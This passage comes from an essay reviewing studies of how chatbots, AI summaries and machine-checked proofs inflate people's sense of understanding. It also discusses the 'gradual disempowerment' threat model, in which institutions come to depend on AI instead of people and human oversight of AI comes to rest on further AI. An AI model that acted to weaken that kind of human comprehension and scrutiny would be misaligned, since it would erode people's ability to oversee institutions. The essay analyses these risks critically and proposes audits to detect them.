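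But Cruz's worry about people does not depend on the technical description. A person can hand her thinking over to a very capable system and overrate what she has learned. The checked proofs are an especially clear case because they remove the question of accuracy. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust OpenAI or its model about the steps.

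A person can be certain that a theorem is true and have no idea why. For example, any group of six people includes either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The group contains 15 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, which makes 32,768 possible patterns. A computer can check them all and confirm that the claim always holds. Someone who has seen only this result can't say whether the claim would still hold for five people.

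A short argument would help her. Let Anna be one of the six. Of the other five, at least three know her or at least three don't. Suppose three know her. If any two of those three know each other, they and Anna all know one another. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same argument works with the roles reversed if three don't know her. With only five people, the first step fails because the four others could split two and two. The claim fails too. If five people sit around a table and each knows only the two beside her, no three all know one another and no three are all strangers.

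Both methods prove the theorem, but only someone who follows the argument about Anna learns how the result depends on the number six. A machine-written proof could be of either kind, or it could contain an illuminating idea buried in thousands of lines of code, and Lean would accept it in every case.

Mathematicians have faced this problem before. Shiffrin and colleagues mention proofs that philosophers have considered controversial because they are too long for any person to verify. A formal check removes most of the doubt about whether such a proof is valid, but there may still be nobody who understands it. Even ordinary mathematics can be somewhat like this. According to Shiffrin and colleagues, John von Neumann once told a struggling student that in mathematics you don't understand things but just get used to them.

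A mathematician who accepts a theorem because the proof assistant Lean verified its proof is under no illusion as long as she recognizes that she doesn't know why the theorem is true. She would risk an illusion of understanding if she then asked a chatbot for the main idea of the proof, read two clear paragraphs and felt that she had grasped it. She could test herself by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions and trying to say which step of the proof would fail.

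Shiffrin and colleagues also describe an illusion of explanatory completeness, in which people admit they don't understand something but assume that the best experts do. This assumption has usually been reasonable for published theorems, because somebody had to think of the proof, but there may be no expert who understands a theorem that a machine proved. The participants who felt they understood glowing rocks a little better because scientists understood them were relying on understanding that someone had. A mathematician who uses a machine-proved theorem could believe she is relying on a colleague's understanding in the same way, even if none of her colleagues understands it.

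Still, people can learn more from the proofs than from the quinine model. Studying the sales figures will never reveal what causes fever, but a proof contains everything needed to show that the theorem is true. People can study it, shorten it and look for the idea that makes it work, but this takes time. At a week per manuscript (an invented figure), one mathematician would need almost fourteen years to understand all 722.

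The warning that science could produce more and understand less is ambiguous, because "less" could mean a smaller amount or a smaller share. If mathematicians come to understand fifty of these results, they will understand more mathematics than before, but a smaller share of the mathematics known to be true. They would understand less in absolute terms only if they stopped working on problems themselves or neglected what they already knew, and having many correct proofs doesn't force them to do either.

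## Ways to expose or reduce the illusion

A self-test like the mathematician's can lower an inflated opinion of what she understands and can also help her understand more. People often confuse these two aims.

The central-bank reader who predicted 9 correct answers and got 7 could close the gap by lowering her prediction or by studying until she got 9, but only studying would teach her more about interest rates.

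### Lowering an inflated rating

Feedback exposes the illusion most directly, as it did for the readers in the study by Withall and colleagues. Trying to explain a mechanism can also expose it.

A lower rating is useful mainly if it changes what a person does next. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested this with 170 high school and university students. The students rated how well they understood how ChatGPT works, how likely they were to submit its ready-made text in an assignment, and how morally acceptable that would be. Eighty then explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its responses, while the other 90 read a university's warning about fraud, unreliable sources and the chance of getting caught. All the students then repeated the three ratings.

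Students who wrote an explanation of how ChatGPT works then rated their understanding of it lower, but they were just as likely to say they would submit its text and found doing so just as acceptable. The warning did not change intentions or moral judgements either. Unexpectedly, students who read the warning rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher, although it did not explain how ChatGPT works. They may have thought the question was about what ChatGPT does. This confusion was common in the other group, where about 36 percent of the explanations described how to use ChatGPT or what it can do.

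The students' intentions averaged only 2.90 out of 7 at the start, so they had little room to fall. Finding that she can't say how ChatGPT chooses its words also doesn't give a student a reason to write her own essay, whereas the central-bank reader who finds she can't explain interest rates has a reason to read more about them. The experiment shows that people can lose an illusion without changing their plans, but it is weak evidence about whether they would go back and study.

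General warnings about AI can also have unwanted effects. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some people a short text on AI literacy before they received advice from ChatGPT. According to Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, an online list of trials with brief summaries, those given the text accepted 48.7 percent of the incorrect recommendations, while the others accepted 55.9 percent. That difference could be due to chance, and the text also made people rely too little on ChatGPT.

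### Chatbots that make people do some of the work

Eleftheriou and colleagues interviewed 16 students about how they used LLMs and then built Deep3, a system with three designs. In one, called future-self explanations, the chatbot answers a question and asks the student to explain the answer in her own words. If her explanation is wrong or incomplete, the chatbot corrects it and asks her to try again.

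With contrastive learning, the chatbot adds counterarguments or plausible wrong alternatives to its answer, then asks questions about them. This resembles the dual explanations that helped some people reject an AI's wrong answers. With guided hints, the chatbot leads the student towards the next step and withholds the solution even when she asks for it, though she can press a button to get a more explicit hint or the full solution.

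The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of these designs or to an ordinary chatbot that gave complete answers. Everyone had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the concept answers out of 3 and the puzzle answers out of 4.

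People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on it and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Both scores were the lowest of the four groups. People who had to explain the answers back rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36 out of 3 on the concept. The ratings and scores are on different scales, but this group rated its understanding lower and scored higher on the concept, so its overestimate must have been smaller. The paper calls this group underconfident, which is odd given its high self-rating.

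Guided hints improved measured understanding the most. People who had them scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on the puzzle than people with the ordinary chatbot. The other two designs raised puzzle scores by 0.70 and 0.74 standard deviations, but neither gain was reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The raw figures are harder to interpret, because the paper reports a gain of 45 percent from hints, or about 0.6 points on a score of 1.40, but a full point from contrastive learning.

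The result for future-self explanations is less certain, because the four groups' scores on the concept did not reliably differ. The researchers report that explaining answers back was more demanding, but overall workload did not reliably differ between the groups either. With about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed real differences.

The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers than the Deep3 designs and lacked their tools for making quizzes and summaries. Any of these differences could have affected the scores. The researchers tested people immediately, so the study doesn't show which design would have left them knowing the most a month later.

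*Beyond Access* (2026) reports a similar result from an undergraduate statistics course. Students who used an LLM in a guided way were the most likely to rate themselves within 10 points of their score on an unaided test. They also did better on such tests than students without an LLM, despite reporting less practice time. On two of the topics, however, the average gap between rating and score did not reliably differ between groups.

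More experiments have tested whether guidance raises scores than whether it helps people judge themselves more accurately. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identify six experiments that randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool. Guidance raised later test scores in four of them. Requiring students to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, written advice added 0.22, a structured sequence of prompts added 0.78, and the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish study added 0.18.

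In the fifth experiment, a tutor designed to support students step by step taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. Written advice did work in another experiment, but the sixth shows that changing how people use AI does not guarantee that they learn more.

People who choose to ask for hints also seem to learn more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found, according to Contractor and Reyes, that people who asked the AI for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than people who asked for answers. But those who asked for hints may have been keener or more able to begin with.

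### Answering before asking

The central-bank reader could write down her own answer before asking the chatbot. She would then have a record of what she knew, which would make it harder to mistake the chatbot's answer for her own knowledge. Ward found something similar with Google, where people's confidence rose less if they had to write an answer before searching.

Answering a question before looking it up can also help people learn. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who did this remembered more than people who looked up the answer immediately. A chatbot could enforce this order better than a worksheet, because it can question a vague answer and refuse to continue until the student has made a real attempt.

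*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025) reports that people retained complex concepts better when they attempted questions before asking AI for help. The study did not measure long-term retention. It also can't show whether people became better judges of what they knew, because someone who remembers more may also become more confident.

Checking an AI's solution may sometimes work as well as attempting a problem. A trial by Ethan Dickey and colleagues, listed by Stanford SCALE, compared solving problems with evaluating AI solutions and found no reliable difference in exam scores. Evaluating a solution takes thought too, so students may benefit from either task as long as they do some of the reasoning.

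### Testing what remains

A reader who tests herself right after closing a summary may still be relying on its wording. If she waits a day or a week, she finds out what she remembers. The test can also help her remember more. Psychologists have found that people remember more in the long run after recalling material than after rereading it, and Eleftheriou and colleagues based Deep3's quizzes on this research. The benefit is greater when people produce an answer than when they choose one from a list.

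In the study by Chromik and colleagues, taking a test did not by itself lower people's ratings of their own understanding. To correct those ratings, readers also have to find out which of their answers were right.

Testing people without AI can reveal that they learned less than their finished work suggests. In an experiment by Christian Bergh and colleagues, summarised by Stanford SCALE, programming students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on a coding task, compared with 69 percent for students without it. But the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent on an immediate recall quiz and 39 percent on another 48 hours later, while the other students scored 53 and 52 percent.

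Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test that day and 3.9 points higher a week later.

The few students who had AI do the work for them submitted first essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than the students who had worked without AI. The group that relied on AI probably had fewer than ten students, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

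After the second test, students who had used AI and those who hadn't underestimated their scores by about the same amount. Both groups thought they had got about 37 percent of the questions right, when the average was 51 percent. But having just answered the questions unaided may have corrected any overconfidence the AI group had felt when they finished with ChatGPT a week earlier.

### Study modes in commercial chatbots

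OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer modes meant to guide students towards an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company built its version by writing special instructions for the model, and warns that its behaviour may be inconsistent. In dozens of informal tests described in *TeachLM* (2025), the three companies' modes often gave answers away and failed to deal with a student's confusion. These tests were not a controlled trial, and the companies may have improved the modes since.

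*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes OpenAI's trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Students prepared for exams with either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube. Those with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

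The comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show that study mode teaches people more than ordinary ChatGPT does. Its published results also cover only exam scores, not whether students knew how much they had learned. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) notes that nobody had yet systematically evaluated OpenAI's or Google's mode in live classrooms.

Independent trials of other AI tutors have had mixed results, according to Stanford SCALE. In a two-year school experiment, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low found that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, raised math achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In a university trial by Jing Liu and colleagues, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students participated much less in the online course. The label "tutor" is therefore weak evidence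 that a product will help students.

### A check to run after a summary

A reader can borrow the most useful parts of these methods without any special software. The central-bank reader might proceed as follows:

1. She closes the summary, writes the causal steps from memory and asks how each one causes the next. She gets stuck on why inflation slows when people spend less. After some thought, she adds that shops with fewer customers find it harder to raise prices.
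2. She changes one condition and predicts the result. Suppose the country imports most of what people buy. She reasons that foreign producers won't lower their prices because one small country is spending less, so a higher interest rate should do little to slow inflation.
3. She compares her answer with a source other than the summary, such as a central bank's own explanation. There she reads that higher interest rates tend to attract foreign investors, whose demand for the country's currency raises its value. Imports then become cheaper, so the higher rate can slow inflation by a route she had missed.

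Finding the mistake exposes the illusion, and adding the missing route to her explanation reduces it. If she had only asked the chatbot whether her steps were correct, it might have said yes, because they match its summary. She can try again a few days later with a different case, such as a rise in the price of oil.

One case can reveal a gap in a reader's understanding, but getting it right doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere. The check also combines methods from different experiments, so their results don't establish how well the combined check works.

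### The cost of checking

People often skip this kind of work when they can. In the contrastive version of Deep3, Eleftheriou and colleagues offered people about 2.5 quizzes per task, and people answered about 0.8. Making the quizzes compulsory might send users back to an ordinary chatbot. The researchers worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, even if they learn more from it.

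There is some evidence of such a reaction. In another trial that Stanford SCALE summarises, programming students who had to reflect before getting a hint wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. If a company makes its study mode optional to avoid annoying people, those who feel they already understand may have the least reason to turn it on.

It is less clear how much time these methods take. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who explained answers back finished the concept task faster than people who used the ordinary chatbot. But the sign of the test statistic suggests that the people who explained answers back were slower, which would be less surprising because they had more to do.

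Even a quick check takes a lot of time if a person runs it on everything. A hypothetical reader who checks a dozen summaries a day, at ten minutes each, would spend two hours on it. She might not need to check them all, because people whom Meyers and colleagues asked to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. Failing an occasional check could make her more cautious about all her summaries, including some that she understands well.

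Readers usually need only remember that they have seen an account of a subject and could look it up again. Fully checking their understanding is worth the effort when they will make a decision, advise someone or argue in public without the source in front of them. They should choose what to check by how much depends on it, because they will not feel unsure about the summaries that leave them with an illusion of understanding.

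## Whether AI mediation could hide a loss of human comprehension

A reader who checks only the summaries she will act on leaves most of what she reads about the economy and government unchecked. This is a reasonable use of her time, but if everyone does this, people could stop understanding the institutions they live under without noticing. The evidence for this is indirect. The worry combines research on illusions of understanding with the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment.

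### What the hypothesis says about comprehension

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas. This dependence forces institutions to serve people at least tolerably well. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, firms and governments that insist on using humans will fall behind those that don't. Institutions will then depend less on people, and votes, strikes and boycotts will lose much of their force, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

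Kulveit and colleagues think comprehension is one of the things people could lose. Markets might become too fast and complicated for people to regulate or make informed decisions about. They compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them. People might also rely on AI for their news and analysis, and in the extreme case AI systems would produce cultural works that no human could fully understand.

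In government, citizens might find decisions harder to understand or criticise. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. Any human review of an AI's decision might depend on more AI. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the law, citizens might need an AI's help to understand it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice this and act together to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the pressures in one part of society spread to the others. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on influencing the state. This explains why people might fail to stop the problem after noticing it, but it doesn't explain why they would miss it in the first place.

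The paper's conclusion adds that AI may cause harms that are hard to recognise in advance, but the main text doesn't discuss illusions of understanding. The paper recommends tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can comprehend it, but not tracking whether people think they comprehend it, which would be necessary to detect an illusion.

### The concealment argument

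An illusion of understanding could explain why people would fail to notice. The argument would go like this:

1. As AI takes over more of the work of institutions, people find the institutions harder to comprehend.
2. People learn about these institutions through accounts that AI systems write.
3. The accounts keep people's feeling of understanding high while their understanding falls.
4. People demand scrutiny of an institution when they feel that they do not understand it.
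5. So the loss of understanding goes unnoticed.

Kulveit and colleagues make the claim about institutions and predict that people will come to rely on AI accounts. Messeri and Crockett argued that scientists might not notice AI narrowing their field, and the claim about people's feelings extends that argument to citizens. The claim about scrutiny is loosely inspired by *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), a study of what happens to people's political views when they discover that they can't explain a policy. None of these researchers puts the steps together or defends the claims about citizens' feelings and scrutiny, so those claims and the conclusion are a reconstruction.

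As it stands, the argument has a logical gap. Someone who calls the fire brigade when she smells smoke will also call it when she sees flames, so blocking the smell doesn't guarantee that she won't call. Likewise, the loss of comprehension is certain to go unnoticed only if nothing but a feeling of not understanding makes people demand scrutiny. That stronger claim is much harder to believe.

### When the alarm would sound

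A small invented model shows how large the illusion would have to be. Suppose the public's understanding of its institutions starts at 60 on a 100-point scale and falls by 6 points a year. People's feeling of understanding runs 10 points higher, so it starts at 70. They raise the alarm when the feeling drops below 50. After *t* years,

understanding = 60 − 6*t*

feeling = 70 − 6*t*

The feeling falls from 52 in year 3 to 46 in year 4, so the alarm sounds in year 4, when understanding is down to 36. If AI accounts add 6 points to the feeling each year without adding any understanding, the feeling stays at 70 and the alarm never sounds, although understanding reaches zero in year 10. Other assumptions give results between these two.

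| What happens to the feeling | Year the alarm sounds | Understanding in that year |
|---|---|---|
| It always equals understanding | 2 | 48 |
| It stays 10 points above understanding | 4 | 36 |
| It starts 10 points above, and AI accounts add 6 points once | 5 | 30 |
| It starts 10 points above, and AI accounts add 3 points every year | 7 | 18 |
| It starts 10 points above, and AI accounts add 6 points every year | Never | – |

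An illusion of constant size only delays the point at which people notice that they understand less. For the loss to stay hidden indefinitely, the illusion has to grow as fast as understanding falls. The argument therefore needs evidence of that growth, and an experiment that finds people overrating what they learned from a chatbot in one afternoon supports, at most, the row in which AI adds its 6 points once.

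The illusion might keep growing, however, because an AI system can make a very complicated institution as easy to read about as a simple one. Suppose the central bank hands its decisions to a system that weighs thousands of quantities in ways no economist can follow. The central-bank reader could still get the same smooth summary about inflation, loans and spending. If her feeling of understanding depends on the summary, it will stay the same while the bank becomes harder to understand, so the illusion will grow even if she becomes no more gullible.

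### Whether institutions will become harder to comprehend

This part of the argument is a forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues mostly present as a possibility. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, people might keep doing enough of the work to go on understanding it.

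Even with rapid progress, an institution that uses AI could become easier to understand. A tax office might have its AI system record every rule it applied to a case, which overworked officials usually don't do. But an AI's written reasons don't necessarily describe what produced its decision, so the record would help only if someone could check it against the system's behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues want AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so they evidently don't think the loss of human comprehension is inevitable. But they also expect competition to discourage such understanding, because a firm that waits for its managers to understand each decision will be slower than one that doesn't.

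A sceptic could reply that there is little comprehension to lose, because citizens have never understood their institutions in detail. Few people can explain how their income tax is calculated, let alone how a central bank chooses an interest rate. This is a good objection to an argument about what each citizen knows individually. But citizens have relied on a community of knowledge in which somebody understood the tax rules and a journalist, lawyer or member of parliament could question that person. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this scrutiny, since people can question human officials and hold them accountable, while an AI's decision process might be too complex for meaningful review.

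AI mediation might also hide a loss of comprehension among specialists. If tax officials stop understanding the tax system, citizens may still feel that it makes sense because they assume that officials understand it, much as people felt they understood glowing rocks slightly better when scientists did. But officials work with the system directly and see its rejected applications and strange bills, so they depend less than the public does on an AI's account of it. This argument therefore needs more support for specialists than for the public, who have less understanding to lose.

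### How often people look behind an AI summary

The best-known figures on this come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record their browsing. In April, the researchers repeated their 68,879 unique Google searches to see which produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places at the top of many results pages. About 18 percent did, and the typical summary was 67 words long.

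When a search page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it on 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26 percent of visits, compared with 16 percent without one).

Some of this difference could come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Google produced a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", and a person with a short question may need only a short answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gaps in clicking and in ending the session remained. They make no causal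 claim, because people were not randomly assigned to see summaries. The researchers also collected the results pages weeks after the original searches, so some pages may have looked different when people saw them.

Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen used a browser extension to test whether Google's AI Overviews cause people to visit fewer other sites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, they randomly assigned 1,065 Americans to ordinary Google, Google with the AI Overviews hidden, or Google's more conversational AI Mode for two weeks in early 2026. The Overviews cut clicks to ordinary results by 38 percent on searches that triggered one, and the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54 to 72 percent. The paper is a draft that has not yet been peer reviewed, but its random assignment makes it much stronger evidence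 that the Overviews themselves reduce visits to other sites than the browsing records are.

More than 95 percent of the people whose Overviews disappeared didn't notice any change. They also rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it about the same as ordinary Google users did. So the summaries led people to visit fewer sources, and those people felt just as well informed. If AI summaries strongly inflated that feeling, we would expect people who saw them to feel better informed, and they didn't. But the ratings were about searching in general, and the survey didn't test what anyone had understood.

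Google disputes that much of value is disappearing. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web* reports that Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has said that clicks are relatively stable and that the Overviews mainly remove visits in which someone picks up a fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that people who clicked after seeing an Overview spent about as long on the sites as people who had searched without one.

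Clicks have also become rarer in search as a whole. According to figures from the research company SparkToro in the same Search Engine Journal article, 41 percent of American Google searches led to at least one click in 2024, compared with 32 percent in the first four months of 2026. The two figures come from different groups of users, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In Pew's records, most searches without an AI summary didn't lead to a click either, so people weren't carefully comparing sources before AI summaries appeared.

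The apparent conflict between a survey by the research firm GWI and Pew's browsing data may arise because the survey counts people, while Pew counted visits. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* reports that half of those in the survey who use AI search every day click through to a cited source, compared with 14 percent of those who use it least. Someone who reads a hundred summaries and opens one source could count as a person who clicks through and still have a click rate of 1 percent.

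All these figures cover searches of every kind, including football scores and opening hours. They show that people often take an AI's short answer without opening its sources, but they don't show that AI is people's main source on the economy or government. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60 percent of adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results and 30 percent said they didn't. People also learn about institutions from television, colleagues and their own tax bills.

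*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information, and that adding references made people trust AI answers more. If hardly anyone opens the references, much of that extra trust comes from sources people haven't read. The loss of variety could also help to conceal a problem, because a reader who sees two accounts disagree learns that the matter is less settled than either suggests.

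AI search doesn't have to narrow what people read, though. The Washington Post randomly gave some readers who searched its site an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 of these readers, reports that the AI search spread their collective attention over more varied material and increased their consumption of shared information. Both groups searched only one newspaper's articles, so the result may not apply to search engines that draw on the whole web, but it suggests that the effect depends on the search tool's design.

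### Officials who learn about the public through AI

AI can also mediate in the other direction, when governments use it to find out what citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues mention public consultations as a form of civic engagement that might lose its effect. The British government already has a tool called Consult for analysing them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says it extracts topics from people's responses and turns them into dashboards for policy makers.

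Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to six questions into themes, which Scottish officials checked and refined. Because the tool was new, officials also reviewed the responses by hand. They agreed with the AI in most cases, and its developers said the disagreements made almost no difference to how the themes ranked.

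The UK government reported an F1 score of 0.76 for Consult's agreement with the human reviewers. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, also from the UK government, reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for a later exercise on the water industry. Human reviewers agreed with each other less, at 0.74. On this evidence, Consult sorts responses about as well as people do.

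But sorting a response correctly is different from understanding it. Suppose a nurse writes that an expensive licence would close small clinics and drive their clients to unlicensed practitioners who work from home. Consult might correctly file her response under both cost and safety. An official who sees that 300 people mentioned cost and 900 mentioned safety (invented figures) won't learn that she thinks a rule meant to make treatment safer could make it more dangerous. He would have to read her response. The dashboard lets him search for it, but he would first have to suspect that someone had made such an argument.

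*Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that officials who worked on the Scottish test also said that Consult "takes away the bias", meaning that it left individual analysts less room to project their own ideas onto the responses. Consult may reduce the bias of individual analysts, but a tool that files every response like the nurse's in the wrong place is still biased, even though it is consistent. The officials' confidence resembles the illusion of objectivity that Messeri and Crockett described in scientists.

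None of this shows that officials understood the public less than before. Someone who reads 2,000 responses forgets most of them, and ministers have long relied on summaries other people wrote. The Scottish officials also compared the AI's account with its sources, which the concealment argument assumes people won't do. That comparison takes much of the time the tool is meant to save, so departments will have a reason to do less of it as their trust in Consult grows.

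### Whether the feeling would stay high while understanding fell

Experiments on individual learners give this step only mixed support. None of them followed people for years as the subject they were learning about became more complicated, so the experiments didn't test whether the gap would widen because AI text stays equally easy to read.

Ordinary life also corrects people's sense of how well they understand things. A woman who thinks she understands the benefits system may find out otherwise when it rejects her claim for a reason she has never heard of. AI could remove some of these corrections by filling in the form for her and dealing with the rejection. She would be better off in most ways, but she would lose a chance to discover that she can't say how earning a little less would have affected her claim.

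The most hopeful objection to the argument is that AI accounts may also raise real comprehension. Readers of AI-written history learned more facts than readers of Wikipedia, and a patient AI tutor could answer questions about the benefits system that no official has time for. If the accounts in the model add 6 points a year to understanding as well as to the feeling of understanding, understanding stays at 60, the feeling stays at 70, and no comprehension is lost. A survey of how well people feel they understand would give the same result as in the version where understanding falls to zero, so a steady feeling doesn't show whether a loss is being hidden. Telling the two cases apart would require asking people what-if questions about the system and comparing their answers with what it does.

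### Whether people who feel ignorant ask for scrutiny

Fernbach and colleagues studied the illusion of explanatory depth in politics. They had 198 Americans rate their understanding of six policies, such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then explain two of them and rate their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

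People's views also became slightly more moderate. Among people who gave their position before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, on a scale where 3 meant strongly for or against. Another group, who gave a position only after explaining and so had no earlier answer to back away from, averaged 1.19. In a second experiment, with 112 people, listing reasons for a position did not have the same moderating effect as explaining how the policy worked. In a third, people who had explained a policy gave less money to groups campaigning on it.

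The finding about moderation has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. None of the main effects were statistically significant. People rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions were no less extreme. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists another failed attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

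People can discover that they don't understand a policy and still support or oppose it as strongly as before. Likewise, students who found that they couldn't explain ChatGPT kept their plans for using it. These findings count against the idea that feeling ignorant reliably changes what people do, but they don't refute the claim about scrutiny, because neither Fernbach and colleagues nor Crawford and Ruscio measured demand for scrutiny. A voter may remain strongly in favour of carbon trading and still want an independent auditor to examine it.

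The original donation result, if it is real, even counts against the argument. Campaign groups help scrutinise governments, and people who had just discovered their ignorance donated less to them. Someone who feels that she doesn't understand a subject may decide to leave it to the experts, while people who ask awkward questions at a bank's annual meeting often feel that they understand banking very well. If AI explanations gave more people that confidence, they might lead to more scrutiny, though some of it would be aimed at the wrong things.

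A more direct test would be to give people an account of an agency's decision, ask half of them to try to explain the decision, and let everyone spend part of their payment on an independent review. If those who had tried to explain it spent more, the claim would have some support. At present it rests mainly on the general idea that people stop inquiring once they feel they understand. Even if people do stop reading at that point, they may still want auditors to investigate.

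### Alarms that don't depend on the feeling

The most obvious alarm that the argument leaves out is bad outcomes. People who are satisfied with their understanding of the pension system will still complain if their pensions don't arrive. Suppose, in the model, that institutions visibly fail once understanding drops below 30, because too few people can correct the institutions' mistakes. This happens in year 6, however well people feel they understand. The AI accounts would then have delayed the alarm by two years rather than prevented it, but people would have only 24 points of understanding left, instead of 36, to work out what had gone wrong.

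The argument can survive this objection only if outcomes stay good. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a case, which they call relative disempowerment. The economy grows and public services work well while people lose their share of influence, and the prosperity may hide the change. Voters can't infer from good results under present arrangements what would happen under different ones. A public that can't work this out might be content and still unable to choose another course. Whether this is a catastrophe depends partly on values, but it would certainly be a loss, and no bad outcome would have revealed it.

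Audits can reveal a loss of understanding before anything fails. An auditor could ask a sample of officials to predict, without consulting their system, what it would do in twenty unusual cases, and then run the cases to check. In the model, yearly tests of this kind would give scores of 60, 54 and 48, and the decline would be plain by the third test. Researchers detected the narrowing of topics in science from publication records, without relying on scientists' impressions of their own fields. The test of officials requires no AI, so auditors could still use it if other human review of AI came to rely on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues worry it will.

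Officials who feel that they understand their system may see no need to pay for an audit, but an audit that the law requires every year takes place regardless. The concealment argument is therefore much stronger for institutions that can decide whether anyone examines them.

Rivals also have reasons to raise the alarm. Opposition parties look for government failures, newspapers look for stories, and firms look for weaknesses in their competitors. The dispute over Google's summaries is a small example. Almost nobody in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the summaries disappeared, but publishers who were losing visitors complained, and researchers measured the effect. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* describes a draft by a second group of researchers, who also found that AI search reduced clicks. People they redirected to AI Mode were less satisfied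 and more likely to try another search engine.

Rivals are less likely to catch each other's mistakes if they rely on the same source. An opposition politician who asks the same AI system about the budget may get the same account as the minister, with the same omissions. The lower variety of AI answers is a reason to take this risk seriously. But a politician who wants to win an election has good reason to consult a different system, a former official or the budget itself, and needs to find only one serious mistake. To show that competition would fail to expose such mistakes, one would have to show that no rival could understand the institution by any route, not just that most people read summaries.

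Finally, many people already distrust AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, and majorities think it is advancing too quickly. This distrust could lead people to call for scrutiny of an AI-run tax office even if they feel they understand it well.

Distrust protects comprehension less well. About half of American adults use chatbots despite the general scepticism, and a person can doubt a source and still feel that she understands the subject. In the road-sign experiment, believing that an AI had written the misleading summary did not reliably protect people from it. A wary citizen might therefore sign a petition for an inquiry into the tax office's AI system and still confidently repeat the AI's summary when a neighbour asks how the tax office works.
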